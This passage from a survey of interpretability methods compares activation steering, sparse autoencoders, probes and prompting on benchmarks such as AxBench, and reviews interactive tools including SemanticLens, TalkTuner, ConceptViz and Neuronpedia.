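The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 2 scores 2, and one rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. A fluent answer that is full of the concept but doesn't address the question, rated 2, 0 and 2, scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. Suppose half of a method's answers leave out the concept and the other half don't address the question. Its average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, but every answer scores 0.

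For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before the user's request. In an example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the model must refer to programming constructs and data structures, even where they are irrelevant, and the user asks how to make a cake.

The table gives averages over the four settings. Detection is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it.

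| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 (a separate model reads the text) | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

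The probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than nearly all of them. The two autoencoder rows differ only in how the researchers chose the feature. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, while steering got slightly worse.

### Prompting as a baseline

Prompting also changes a model's activations. To measure this change, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token.

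They therefore trained a vector v together with a gate that sets its strength at each token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Suppose w = (1, 0) and b = −1. At a token with activation (3, 2), the gate is 2, so the method adds 2αv. At a token with activation (0.5, 2), the gate is 0, so the activation doesn't change. Training adjusted v, w and b so that the steered activations resembled the prompted ones.

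With such a gate at every layer, the method beat the published AxBench scores for prompting by 0.871 to 0.731 on Gemma 2 2B and by 1.120 to 1.075 on Gemma 2 9B. At the same level of coherence, it was also better than prompting at giving three models character traits, by margins that ranged from slight to clear. It was less reliable for instructions about format. On Gemma 2 9B, the best steering method followed 71.9% of these, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Combining prompting with a single-layer version of the method raised the figure to 93.1%.

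In this case, studying how the model responds to prompts did lead to better steering. But on most of the format tests, training the vector and gate to produce the right text worked better than training them to match the prompted activations.

AxBench also doesn't measure much of the damage that steering can do. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 activation steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the same two Gemma models. Besides fluency and relevance, it measured effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects, averaged over 11 measures.

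The table shows part of the trade-off for 50 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. Concept presence and relevance are again scored from 0 to 2. The last column is the share of the overall improvement in English that remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept presence, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Improvement retained |
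|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.197 | 100% |
| Gated steering at every layer | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.585 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.562 | 66% |
| Difference of averages | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.606 | 46% |

Gated steering brings out the concept more strongly than prompting but gives less relevant answers, which an operator who needs the stronger effect may accept. The average over 11 measures weights them equally, which will not suit every use. For example, someone running a mathematics tutor cares more about lost accuracy than about a change in refusals.

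### Choosing features by what they do

Autoencoders scored low on AxBench partly because of the features Wu and colleagues used. They relied on labels based on the texts that activate each feature, and acknowledged that many of these labels were shallow.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular words. They apply the logit lens to a feature's direction and list its top 20 tokens. They then take the words that activate the feature most strongly, and the input score is the share of these words that are on the list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure how much this promotes a token on the list.

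One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength made the model describe a girl whose hair was a mess. Few features scored high on both measures. Input features were most common in the first half of the network and output features in the last third.

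In Arad and colleagues' experiments, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546, less than a twofold improvement. They also compare 0.546 with the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues reported, which makes the improvement look nearly threefold. At layer 31, the filter raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. The filter also removes the hardest concepts from the average, while the other methods' averages include them.

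Better labels help too. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature got the label "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. With these labels and a separate steering strength for each feature, autoencoders came close to LoRA's published score on several subjects. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and remained ahead.

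Filtering the features further by their effects made only a modest difference in this study. So the texts that activate a feature can sometimes indicate its effects, if the label is good and the concept is common.

### Readability across 90 autoencoders

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders with more readable features also steer better. They trained 90 autoencoders, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured readability by how well automatic labels predicted a feature's activity on new texts, and they scored steering by applying AxBench's method to 100 features from each autoencoder.

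They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Across the 90 autoencoders, the correlation between readability and steering performance was 0.298. Leaving ties aside, this means the more readable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 features active per token, and not clearly different from zero among those with several hundred.

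Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the model's next-token probabilities. They amplified each feature and measured the change in the model's confidence, calculated from the average log-probability of the most likely tokens. They treated features that caused a large change in either direction as candidates for steering. On Gemma 2 2B, this selection raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for selection by output score.

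They report that the correlation between readability and steering disappears after this selection. But the figure they base this on, −0.069, is the correlation of readability with the percentage improvement from selection, not with the steering score itself. If selection raised a readable autoencoder's score from 0.2 to 0.4 and a less readable one's from 0.1 to 0.2, both would improve by 100%, but the readable one would still steer twice as well. The result shows that readability does not predict how much selection will help. A separate calculation would be needed to tell whether more readable autoencoders still steer better afterwards.

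### Why prediction and control come apart

Bhalla and colleagues use Wattenberg and Viégas's term "predict/control discrepancy" for the finding that the features that predict a behaviour often aren't the ones that change it. In terms of Pearl's causal ladder, detecting a behaviour requires only an association, but steering requires an intervention that changes the behaviour and keeps the text relevant and fluent.

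A transformer also uses the same activation for two jobs. At the word "coffee", the activation has to represent that word and help predict the next one, which might be "cup". A detector can do well using only the information about the current word. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that autoencoders, probes and steering vectors tend to capture information about past tokens, while the lenses capture information about upcoming ones. In their tests, autoencoder edits were nearly at right angles to lens edits for the same topic, even when both succeeded.

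Detectors can also rely on anything that tends to accompany a concept. If every training text about yoga also mentions a studio, a probe may learn "studio" and still classify perfectly. Adding the probe's direction then promotes "studio" instead of "yoga". Bhalla and colleagues offer this explanation for the weak results of probes and steering vectors.

Finally, steering strength has no equivalent in detection, where doubling every score leaves the ranking of texts the same. Doubling a steering vector can ruin the answer. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers less relevant for every method whose strength they varied.

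A method can also steer well without explaining how the model works. Prompting controls these models better than almost any other method, but a successful prompt does not show which parts of the network produced the result.

### Small models, simple concepts and AI judges

All of these comparisons used models with at most 9 billion weights, mostly from the Gemma 2 family, which dates from 2024. Prompting improved more than ReFT-r1 with model size. At layer 20, its AxBench score rose from 0.731 on the 2-billion-weight model to 1.075 on the 9-billion-weight model, while ReFT-r1's rose from 0.509 to 0.630. Current models are much better at following instructions, so prompting may be even harder to beat on them, but these comparisons didn't test that.

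The concepts were also mostly topics that a person can name in a few words, and the task was to add them. Operators often want to remove something instead, such as flattery, or to maintain a behaviour when a user tries to override it. Heyman and Vandeputte note that a malicious prompt can override a steering instruction. A comparison on harmless requests does not test prompting for this weakness.

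The AI judges also make mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found steered texts that matched the label closely or exactly but received a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, students rated some aspects more generously than the judge did, though there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

An explanation of a feature may be correct even if steering with that feature scores poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage". The damage makes steering less useful in a product, but steering can still show what a feature does. If turning up a "baseball" feature produces broken sentences about baseball, the label has passed a causal test even though the text scores badly.

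### What should interpretability research be judged by?

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge its work by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. They call research actionable if it leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability. They assess the work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well that action has been tested.

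The strongest argument for practical tests is that they expose errors that comparisons between interpretability methods miss. A new autoencoder may outperform ten older ones and still work less well than a prompt. Researchers should therefore compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning, and check for damage to unrelated abilities. They do not yet get much credit for doing so. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

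Steering is only one such action. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics project that estimated how each training demonstration affected the robot's behaviour, removed the harmful ones, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the data. Another project extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. A method that scores poorly on AxBench could still be useful for selecting training data or teaching people.

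Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a narrower, "pragmatic" approach. They are mainly concerned with safety, while Orgad and colleagues also count better performance as a goal. As Orgad and colleagues describe it, the pragmatic approach is to work on specific problems and use proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the real goal, to learn quickly what works. The argument for proxy tasks is that "understanding" has no agreed measure, so a team can pursue it for years without noticing that a method is failing. The DeepMind group's test of autoencoders on harmful requests is one example of a proxy task. The approach depends on choosing good proxies, and defenders of autoencoders replied that this task tested the wrong use.

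Others, including Srinivas, who complained that feature attribution has no agreed definition, want researchers to settle what a correct explanation is before they build more methods. Without a definition, a benchmark may reward something other than correctness. Deletion tests, for example, can rank methods differently depending on what values replace the deleted inputs. Practical success can't replace a definition, because an intervention can work for the wrong reason, as the tests of ROME at different layers suggest.

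David Bau, a co-author of the work on ROME, defends curiosity-driven research for a different reason. He argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree and give examples, including an early account of feed-forward blocks as key-value memories, which recommended no action but helped inspire model editing. They reply that tracking practical results would strengthen the field, and that this doesn't require every study to produce them. Tracking practical results is a reasonable way to assess claims of usefulness, but a poor way to assess whether an explanation is true. The relevant evidence for that is whether the explanation's predictions hold when someone changes the model.

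The computer scientist Jessica Hullman appeals to decision theory, which makes "useful" more precise. On this approach, an explanation is worth the improvement it allows in a stated decision:

value = best expected result with the explanation − best expected result without it

A probe that detects wrong answers can be useful even if it is useless for steering. Suppose a company must decide whether to release each of a model's answers, and a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −4, and a withheld one 0. If 90% of answers are right, releasing them all yields an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 per answer. If a probe flags half of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, withholding the flagged answers raises the average to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the probe adds 0.2 per answer. If a wrong answer were worth −1 instead, the same probe would add 0.05.

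This calculation gives the most an ideal decision-maker could gain, and real users may gain less. It also requires someone to specify in advance the decision and how harmful each kind of error would be, which nobody can do yet for the exploratory research that Bau defends.

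## Which methods suit an interactive visual tool

An interactive interpretability tool displays part of what a model computes, lets someone change it, and then displays the new output. A method can do well on benchmarks and still make a poor tool, for example if each result takes ten minutes or if nobody can tell what the controls refer to. A good tool needs five things:

- units that a person recognises, such as a word, a tree or an angry tone
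- results within seconds, so that a user can try several ideas in a row
- a control that the user can reverse
- a view of the output before and after the change
- a sign of side effects, including effects on inputs that aren't on the screen

The last is the hardest to provide, and most existing tools leave users to notice side effects for themselves.

### SemanticLens: a slider for each component

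Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, added sliders to SemanticLens, a web tool for image models such as CLIP. CLIP scores how well an image matches each of several texts, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with labels such as "doctor" and "nurse". A sparse autoencoder splits CLIP's representation of the image into components, and the tool describes each component in words. The user then works in four steps:

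1. **Predict.** The user picks an image, and the tool shows the predicted class and the model's confidence.
2. **Review.** The tool ranks the components by their attribution, which is a component's activation times the gradient of the output with respect to it. For each component, it also shows images that strongly activate it.
3. **Hypothesise.** The user guesses which component caused the mistake.
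4. **Test.** The user moves that component's slider and runs the model again.

The slider changes the component's activation a according to

a′ = a(1 + m)

where m runs from −1 to 1. In one example, CLIP labels a person "nurse" rather than "doctor", and a component for "woman" has an activation of 3.3. Setting m to −1 removes the component, setting it to 0.5 raises the activation to 4.95, and setting it to 1 doubles it to 6.6. Because the slider multiplies, it can't introduce a concept that is absent from the image. An activation of 0 stays at 0 for every value of m, whereas clamping, the method behind Golden Gate Claude, can switch on an inactive feature.

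The tool also works on a medical version of CLIP. Someone had written the word "regular" across a picture of a melanoma, and the model misclassified the image. The component with the highest attribution responded to text, and suppressing it restored the correct diagnosis.

### Eight experts and two faults

Labarta and colleagues watched eight machine learning researchers and engineers use the tool in sessions of about 40 minutes. Only one had tried activation steering before. In the first task, text in the picture overrode what the picture showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted CLIP's predictions towards lower-status jobs. In each task, participants first saw only the attributions and descriptions, then got the sliders.

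| Outcome | Text in the picture | Gender and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the component responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Mean number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

(One table in the paper gives the last figure as 1.3, but the eight counts listed there add up to 12, which makes the mean 1.5.)

Before they had the sliders, all eight participants looked for components that seemed to be associated with the mistake. With the sliders, all eight ran at least one causal test, and six stated a hypothesis first. Before using the sliders, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because they were plausible and consistent. Afterward, six based their trust on how the model had responded.

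A model's observed responses are a better basis for trust than an explanation's plausibility, but a user can correct a fault without understanding it. The tool showed the true label beside each case, so a participant could keep moving sliders until the prediction matched. One participant corrected the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the component responsible.

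Seven participants suppressed suspicious components, and only two tried amplifying helpful ones. One participant did both, cutting "zebra" from 72% to 11% and raising "banana" to 80%. The layout may have encouraged suppression because it listed the components that contributed most to the wrong prediction first.

Both faults in the study were easy to see in the pictures, and everyone corrected them, so the results can't show how much the tool would help with subtler faults. The gender task always came second, so practice may explain why it took fewer attempts. The sliders always came after the attributions, so growing familiarity may explain part of the change in reasoning.

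Only one participant understood that the slider multiplies an activation. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another thought it fine-tuned the model. Someone who believes the slider changes the weights may think they have repaired the model for every image, when the change affects only the current run. A short label next to the slider could prevent that mistake.

The participant who understood the slider also suggested showing a global score, so that users could judge whether a local correction was worth its wider effects. Suppose a tool holds out 200 labelled images and tests the model on them after each change. If a correction fixes 3 predictions but introduces 9 new errors, accuracy falls by 6 in 200, or 3 percentage points. SemanticLens has no such score, and adding one seems the most useful single improvement to it.

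### GAN Dissection: adding trees and doors to a picture

Researchers had built a tool for changing a network's units by hand several years earlier. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Each unit in a layer of the generator has a grid of activations that corresponds to positions in the image. To find out what a unit represents, the researchers compared the area where it was most active with the area that a separate program had labelled as, say, a tree:

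IoU = area in both / area in either

If the unit covers 100 pixels, the tree covers 120 and they share 80, the score is 80 / (100 + 120 − 80) = 0.57. One real unit scored 0.34 for dining tables of many shapes and colours.

A high score shows only that a unit and an object occur together, so the researchers forced sets of units on and off and measured how much the amount of the object changed. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used the same interventions for image editing, letting a person change objects such as trees and doors by acting directly on the units.

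Switching units on and off suits images because people can see the whole result at once. In a network that generates church scenes, switching off 20 units associated with trees removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 units associated with doors added a door whose size and style matched the building.

But the control doesn't work everywhere. The generator didn't add doors to the sky or to trees, and trying to remove tables and chairs from conference rooms shrank them but rarely made them disappear. A user who clicks on the sky and sees no change can't tell whether the tool has failed or later layers have cancelled the edit. The 2018 paper outlines the areas of each example image where a door can appear, and an editing tool could do the same.

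Some units are also easier to recognise than others. People described what activated each of 512 units in a network that generates images of living rooms, and at least half of the descriptions agreed for only 201 units. A tool for the public should probably hide the rest.

Units without object names can still be useful to an expert. It took about ten minutes to find 20 units that caused visible flaws in a generator's images. When the researchers switched these off, people judged the changed image more realistic in 72.4% of comparisons. Switching off 20 random units gave 49.9%, which shows that the choice of units made the difference.

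### TalkTuner: what a chatbot assumes about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard beside a chat window. Linear probes read what the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older Meta model, indicate about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and the dashboard shows a percentage for each. The user can pin an attribute at 0% or 100%, get a new answer, and later remove the pin, but changes in text are harder to spot than changes in a picture.

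The percentages come from reading probes, while the pins use separate control probes. To train the reading probes, the researchers added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and used its last token. For the control probes, they used the last token of the user's message. They tested both kinds on 30 questions per attribute by steering the model towards contrasting users and having GPT-4 match each answer to the right user. The control probes succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases and the reading probes in 80% to 93%, although the reading probes were slightly more accurate as detectors. A designer who adds controls to a display therefore can't assume that the best direction for reading an attribute is also the best for steering it.

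Chen and colleagues gave 19 people, mostly students and researchers, an ordinary chat window, one with the dashboard, and one with both the dashboard and controls. After six turns, the dashboard was right about participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

A dashboard reading that is wrong about the user can still help explain the model's behavior. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard correctly showed that the model represented him as a woman. The panel should therefore make clear that it shows the model's assumptions, not facts about the user.

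The controls also changed the content of the answers, not just their tone. In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights after they set the user's socioeconomic status to low. A participant who made the same change while planning a 10-day trip to the Maldives got an 8-day itinerary. The dashboard gave no warning of either effect, and people noticed them only by reading the answers.

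Participants strongly wanted to see the dashboard (6.11 out of 7) and to use its controls (6.00), and five volunteered that they preferred the controls to writing long prompts. But five found it uncomfortable to see the model's assumptions about them, and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard described them correctly, which is risky because a model can guess a user's age correctly and still make up flight times.

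### Where a steering slider should stop

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, tested how people perceive different strengths of steering. They added vectors for six emotions at every layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Then 190 people rated the texts from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility. The table shows the average rating of the intended emotion:

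| Emotion | No steering | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Joy peaked at 4.63 with a strength of 0.30, so the last step of the slider reduced it. Steering towards surprise made the text harder to understand without making it more surprising, so a tool shouldn't offer a slider for surprise.

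Text quality began to decline above a strength of about 0.15, most steeply for disgust and surprise. For joy and sadness, it declined only slightly, at the highest strengths. Each slider therefore needs its own limit. These limits depend on how many layers receive the vector, so designers have to measure them again if they change the layers.

Steering towards anger also made the texts seem more disgusted and sadder to readers. An automatic classifier detected the extra disgust, but its scores for unintended emotions mostly stayed level or fell, so a warning based on it would have missed much of what readers noticed. Its scores for the intended emotion were closer to people's ratings. Automatic ratings of comprehensibility also followed the human ones closely, so a tool could use them to show when a slider is starting to make the text harder to understand.

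One person's impression of a single text isn't a reliable check either. For the five emotions that responded to steering, agreement between individual raters was only 0.24 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for averages of ten raters. Diallo and colleagues used only single-turn prompts, so it's unclear whether the same limits would hold in a long conversation.

### Finding one feature among thousands

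A tool can list six emotions in a menu, but 16,384 autoencoder features are too many to list, so users need a way to search them. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of six linked views that helps users find a feature and test it. The user enters a concept, chooses a layer with many matching features and picks a feature on a map. Other views show the feature's details, its activation on the user's own text, and the model's output at several steering strengths side by side.

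One of the plots helps expose wrong labels. It ranks sample texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they match its label, then plots the two rankings against each other. If the label fits, the texts lie near a diagonal. For a feature labelled as referring to plants, one text far from the diagonal was about a factory. The feature responded to the word "plant" in both senses, which its label didn't mention.

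Twelve computer science students who already knew about sparse autoencoders gave ConceptViz average ratings of 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 on ten questions. The students liked the tool, but they didn't compare it with another, so we can't tell from the ratings whether it helped them find better features than a plain search would. Li and colleagues report that searching and drawing remained responsive with up to one million features, although preparing the map takes much longer as the number of features grows.

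Other systems focus on the map of features. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, which arranges the labels of 36,864 features from a small model, SmolLM2, at several levels of detail. A user can start with broad groups and zoom in on one, such as punctuation, to find a rare feature for dashes and list markers. Users can browse features but can't use them to steer the model, and the paper reports no user study.

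ConceptViz and Concept Explorer both place features according to the text of their labels, not their directions in the model. If a language model has mislabelled a feature, the feature appears among features with similar labels, so its position seems to confirm the wrong label.

Flattening the space also distorts distances. On a page, at most three points can all be the same distance apart, but in a space of 2,304 dimensions, 2,304 perpendicular unit vectors are all √2 apart. A flat map of those vectors has to place some pairs too close together and others too far apart.

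*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a graph beside the map. The method covers the features with small overlapping regions, draws a node for each region, and connects two nodes if their regions share a feature. In one example, two features related to music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space. The map distorted their closeness, but the graph kept them in one node. The graph depends on the size of the regions, and the team illustrated it with selected examples instead of testing it with users.

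### Neuronpedia and Goodfire

Neuronpedia combines many of these functions in a browser, including search over more than 50 million features and other vectors. Its steering page lets users set the steering strength and the random seed. The seed matters when comparing outputs before and after steering, because a language model that samples its words can give two different answers even without steering. Fixing the seed removes some of this noise, but once one word differs, the rest of the text can diverge too. Comparing several samples with and without steering would be fairer.

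The site's graph page lets users read an attribution graph and test it in the same place. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) again uses the example of the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the "capital" group changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", while suppressing the "Texas" group changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. Users can also add a feature that isn't in the graph, such as one for California. Lin describes the results as strong evidence for the proposed steps, but not proof.

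Graphs become crowded quickly. In August 2025, the page limited prompts for one model, Qwen3-4B, to 64 tokens and had a button to spread out any graph of more than 16 tokens. Sixty-four tokens is enough for a question about Dallas but not for a typical conversation with a chatbot.

Goodfire offered a simpler interface from September 2024, a chat window with adjustable features for Llama 3 8B. A February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* lists the interface and its API as deprecated without giving a reason, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the method failed.

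Goodfire found that some features reliably changed the output, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. One feature was usually enough to strengthen a behaviour, but preventing it often meant suppressing several, perhaps because other features made up for the missing one. A single "off" slider may therefore work less well in a language model, even though most SemanticLens users succeeded by suppression. A tool could test features beforehand and display only those that change the output, or group similar ones under one control.

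### Matching the chart to the data

*Visualizing Interpretability* (Davis, 2025) proposes a prototype with three kinds of chart. A Sankey diagram uses the width of bands to show how much flows from one place to another. A treemap divides a rectangle into smaller ones whose areas show parts of a whole, and a hexbin plot counts the data points in each cell of a grid. Davis drew on one interview with a researcher and a survey whose published chart shows two responses. The prototype had not yet had a usability test, so it offers design ideas but no evidence that these charts help.

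Sankey diagrams and treemaps can't easily show negative numbers. In the earlier example, the contributions to the "Texas" feature were 6, 1.5 and −0.5. In a Sankey diagram, bands of widths 6, 1.5 and 0.5 would appear to total 8 instead of 7. A graph with one colour for positive contributions and another for negative ones avoids this.

The table adds charts for the other kinds of data that these tools display:

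| Data | Suitable chart | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the words or pixels of one input | Coloured overlay with a separate colour for each sign | State the baseline next to the picture |
| One trait over a conversation | Line chart by turn | Show the range for normal answers |
| Contributions from layer to layer | Node graph, or a Sankey diagram if all are positive | Show how much pruning has removed |
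| Parts of a positive total, such as active features | Treemap | Areas can't represent negative values |
| Joint activations of two neurons over many texts | Hexbin plot | Activity together doesn't show that one causes the other |
| Similarity among thousands of features | Zoomable map | List the true nearest neighbours as well |
| Output at several steering strengths | Texts side by side | Use several samples at each strength |

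### Ratings for the eight families

A tool can use one method for display and another for control. For a language model, a sensible design would use probes as gauges, steering vectors as sliders, and a reserved set of test prompts to detect side effects. It should also let users try a written instruction, since prompting often steers a model better than changing its activations. Sliders would then be worth including only if they gave finer control, required less typing or helped users learn.

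A fast interactive tool may still need a lot of computing power to prepare. For example, a large autoencoder has to be trained first, but after that, moving a slider for one of its features only requires running the model again.

Methods whose output is easiest to read can also be the most misleading, because users have no reason to doubt a fluent paragraph or a neat heat map unless the tool lets them test it. The last column of the table reflects this risk as well as the five needs.

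| Family | Recognisable units | Speed and computing cost | Reversible control, before and after | Sign of side effects | Risk of a persuasive but false display | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Good: words and image patches | Good for gradients; poor for LIME, which needs thousands of runs | Poor: users can edit only the input | None needed, as the internals don't change | High: a map can outline an object that the network ignored | Fair: for inspection only |
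| Probes and lenses | Good: chosen traits or single words | Good: little work beyond running the model | Fair: control may need a different direction from reading | Fair: other probes can track other traits | Medium: the model may not use the concept shown | Good as gauges |
| Natural language autoencoders | Good: plain English | Poor: costly to train and slow to run | Fair: users can edit the text, but the effect is unreliable | Poor: no standard check | High: fluent text with invented details | Poor for live use; fair for audits |
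| Causal tracing and weight editing | Fair: facts are clear, layers are not | Poor: tracing needs a run for each layer and token | Poor: edits last until someone restores the weights | Poor: related facts need separate tests | High: the map may not show where to edit | Poor |
| Steering vectors | Good: named traits | Good: one addition at each steered layer | Good: a slider that resets at once | Fair: automatic scores catch loss of clarity but miss some other changes | Medium: the effect can be wider than the name | Good for control |
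| Sparse autoencoders | Fair: many features, uneven labels | Good once trained; training is expensive | Good: a slider for each feature | Poor unless the tool reruns a test set | Medium: labels and maps can mislead | Good for exploring and testing |
| Attribution graphs | Fair: people have to group the features | Fair: each prompt needs a new graph, and transcoders are expensive to train | Good: users can steer the groups they see | Fair: later features show some effects, on one prompt | High: a tidy diagram can hide errors and missing steps | Fair: for specialists and short prompts |
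| Concept bottlenecks | Good: concepts that people chose | Good: only the last step has to run again, but the model needs special training | Good: users correct a score and see the new result | Good for the last step, where the effect is calculable | Medium: a score can carry hidden information | Good where the concepts cover the task |
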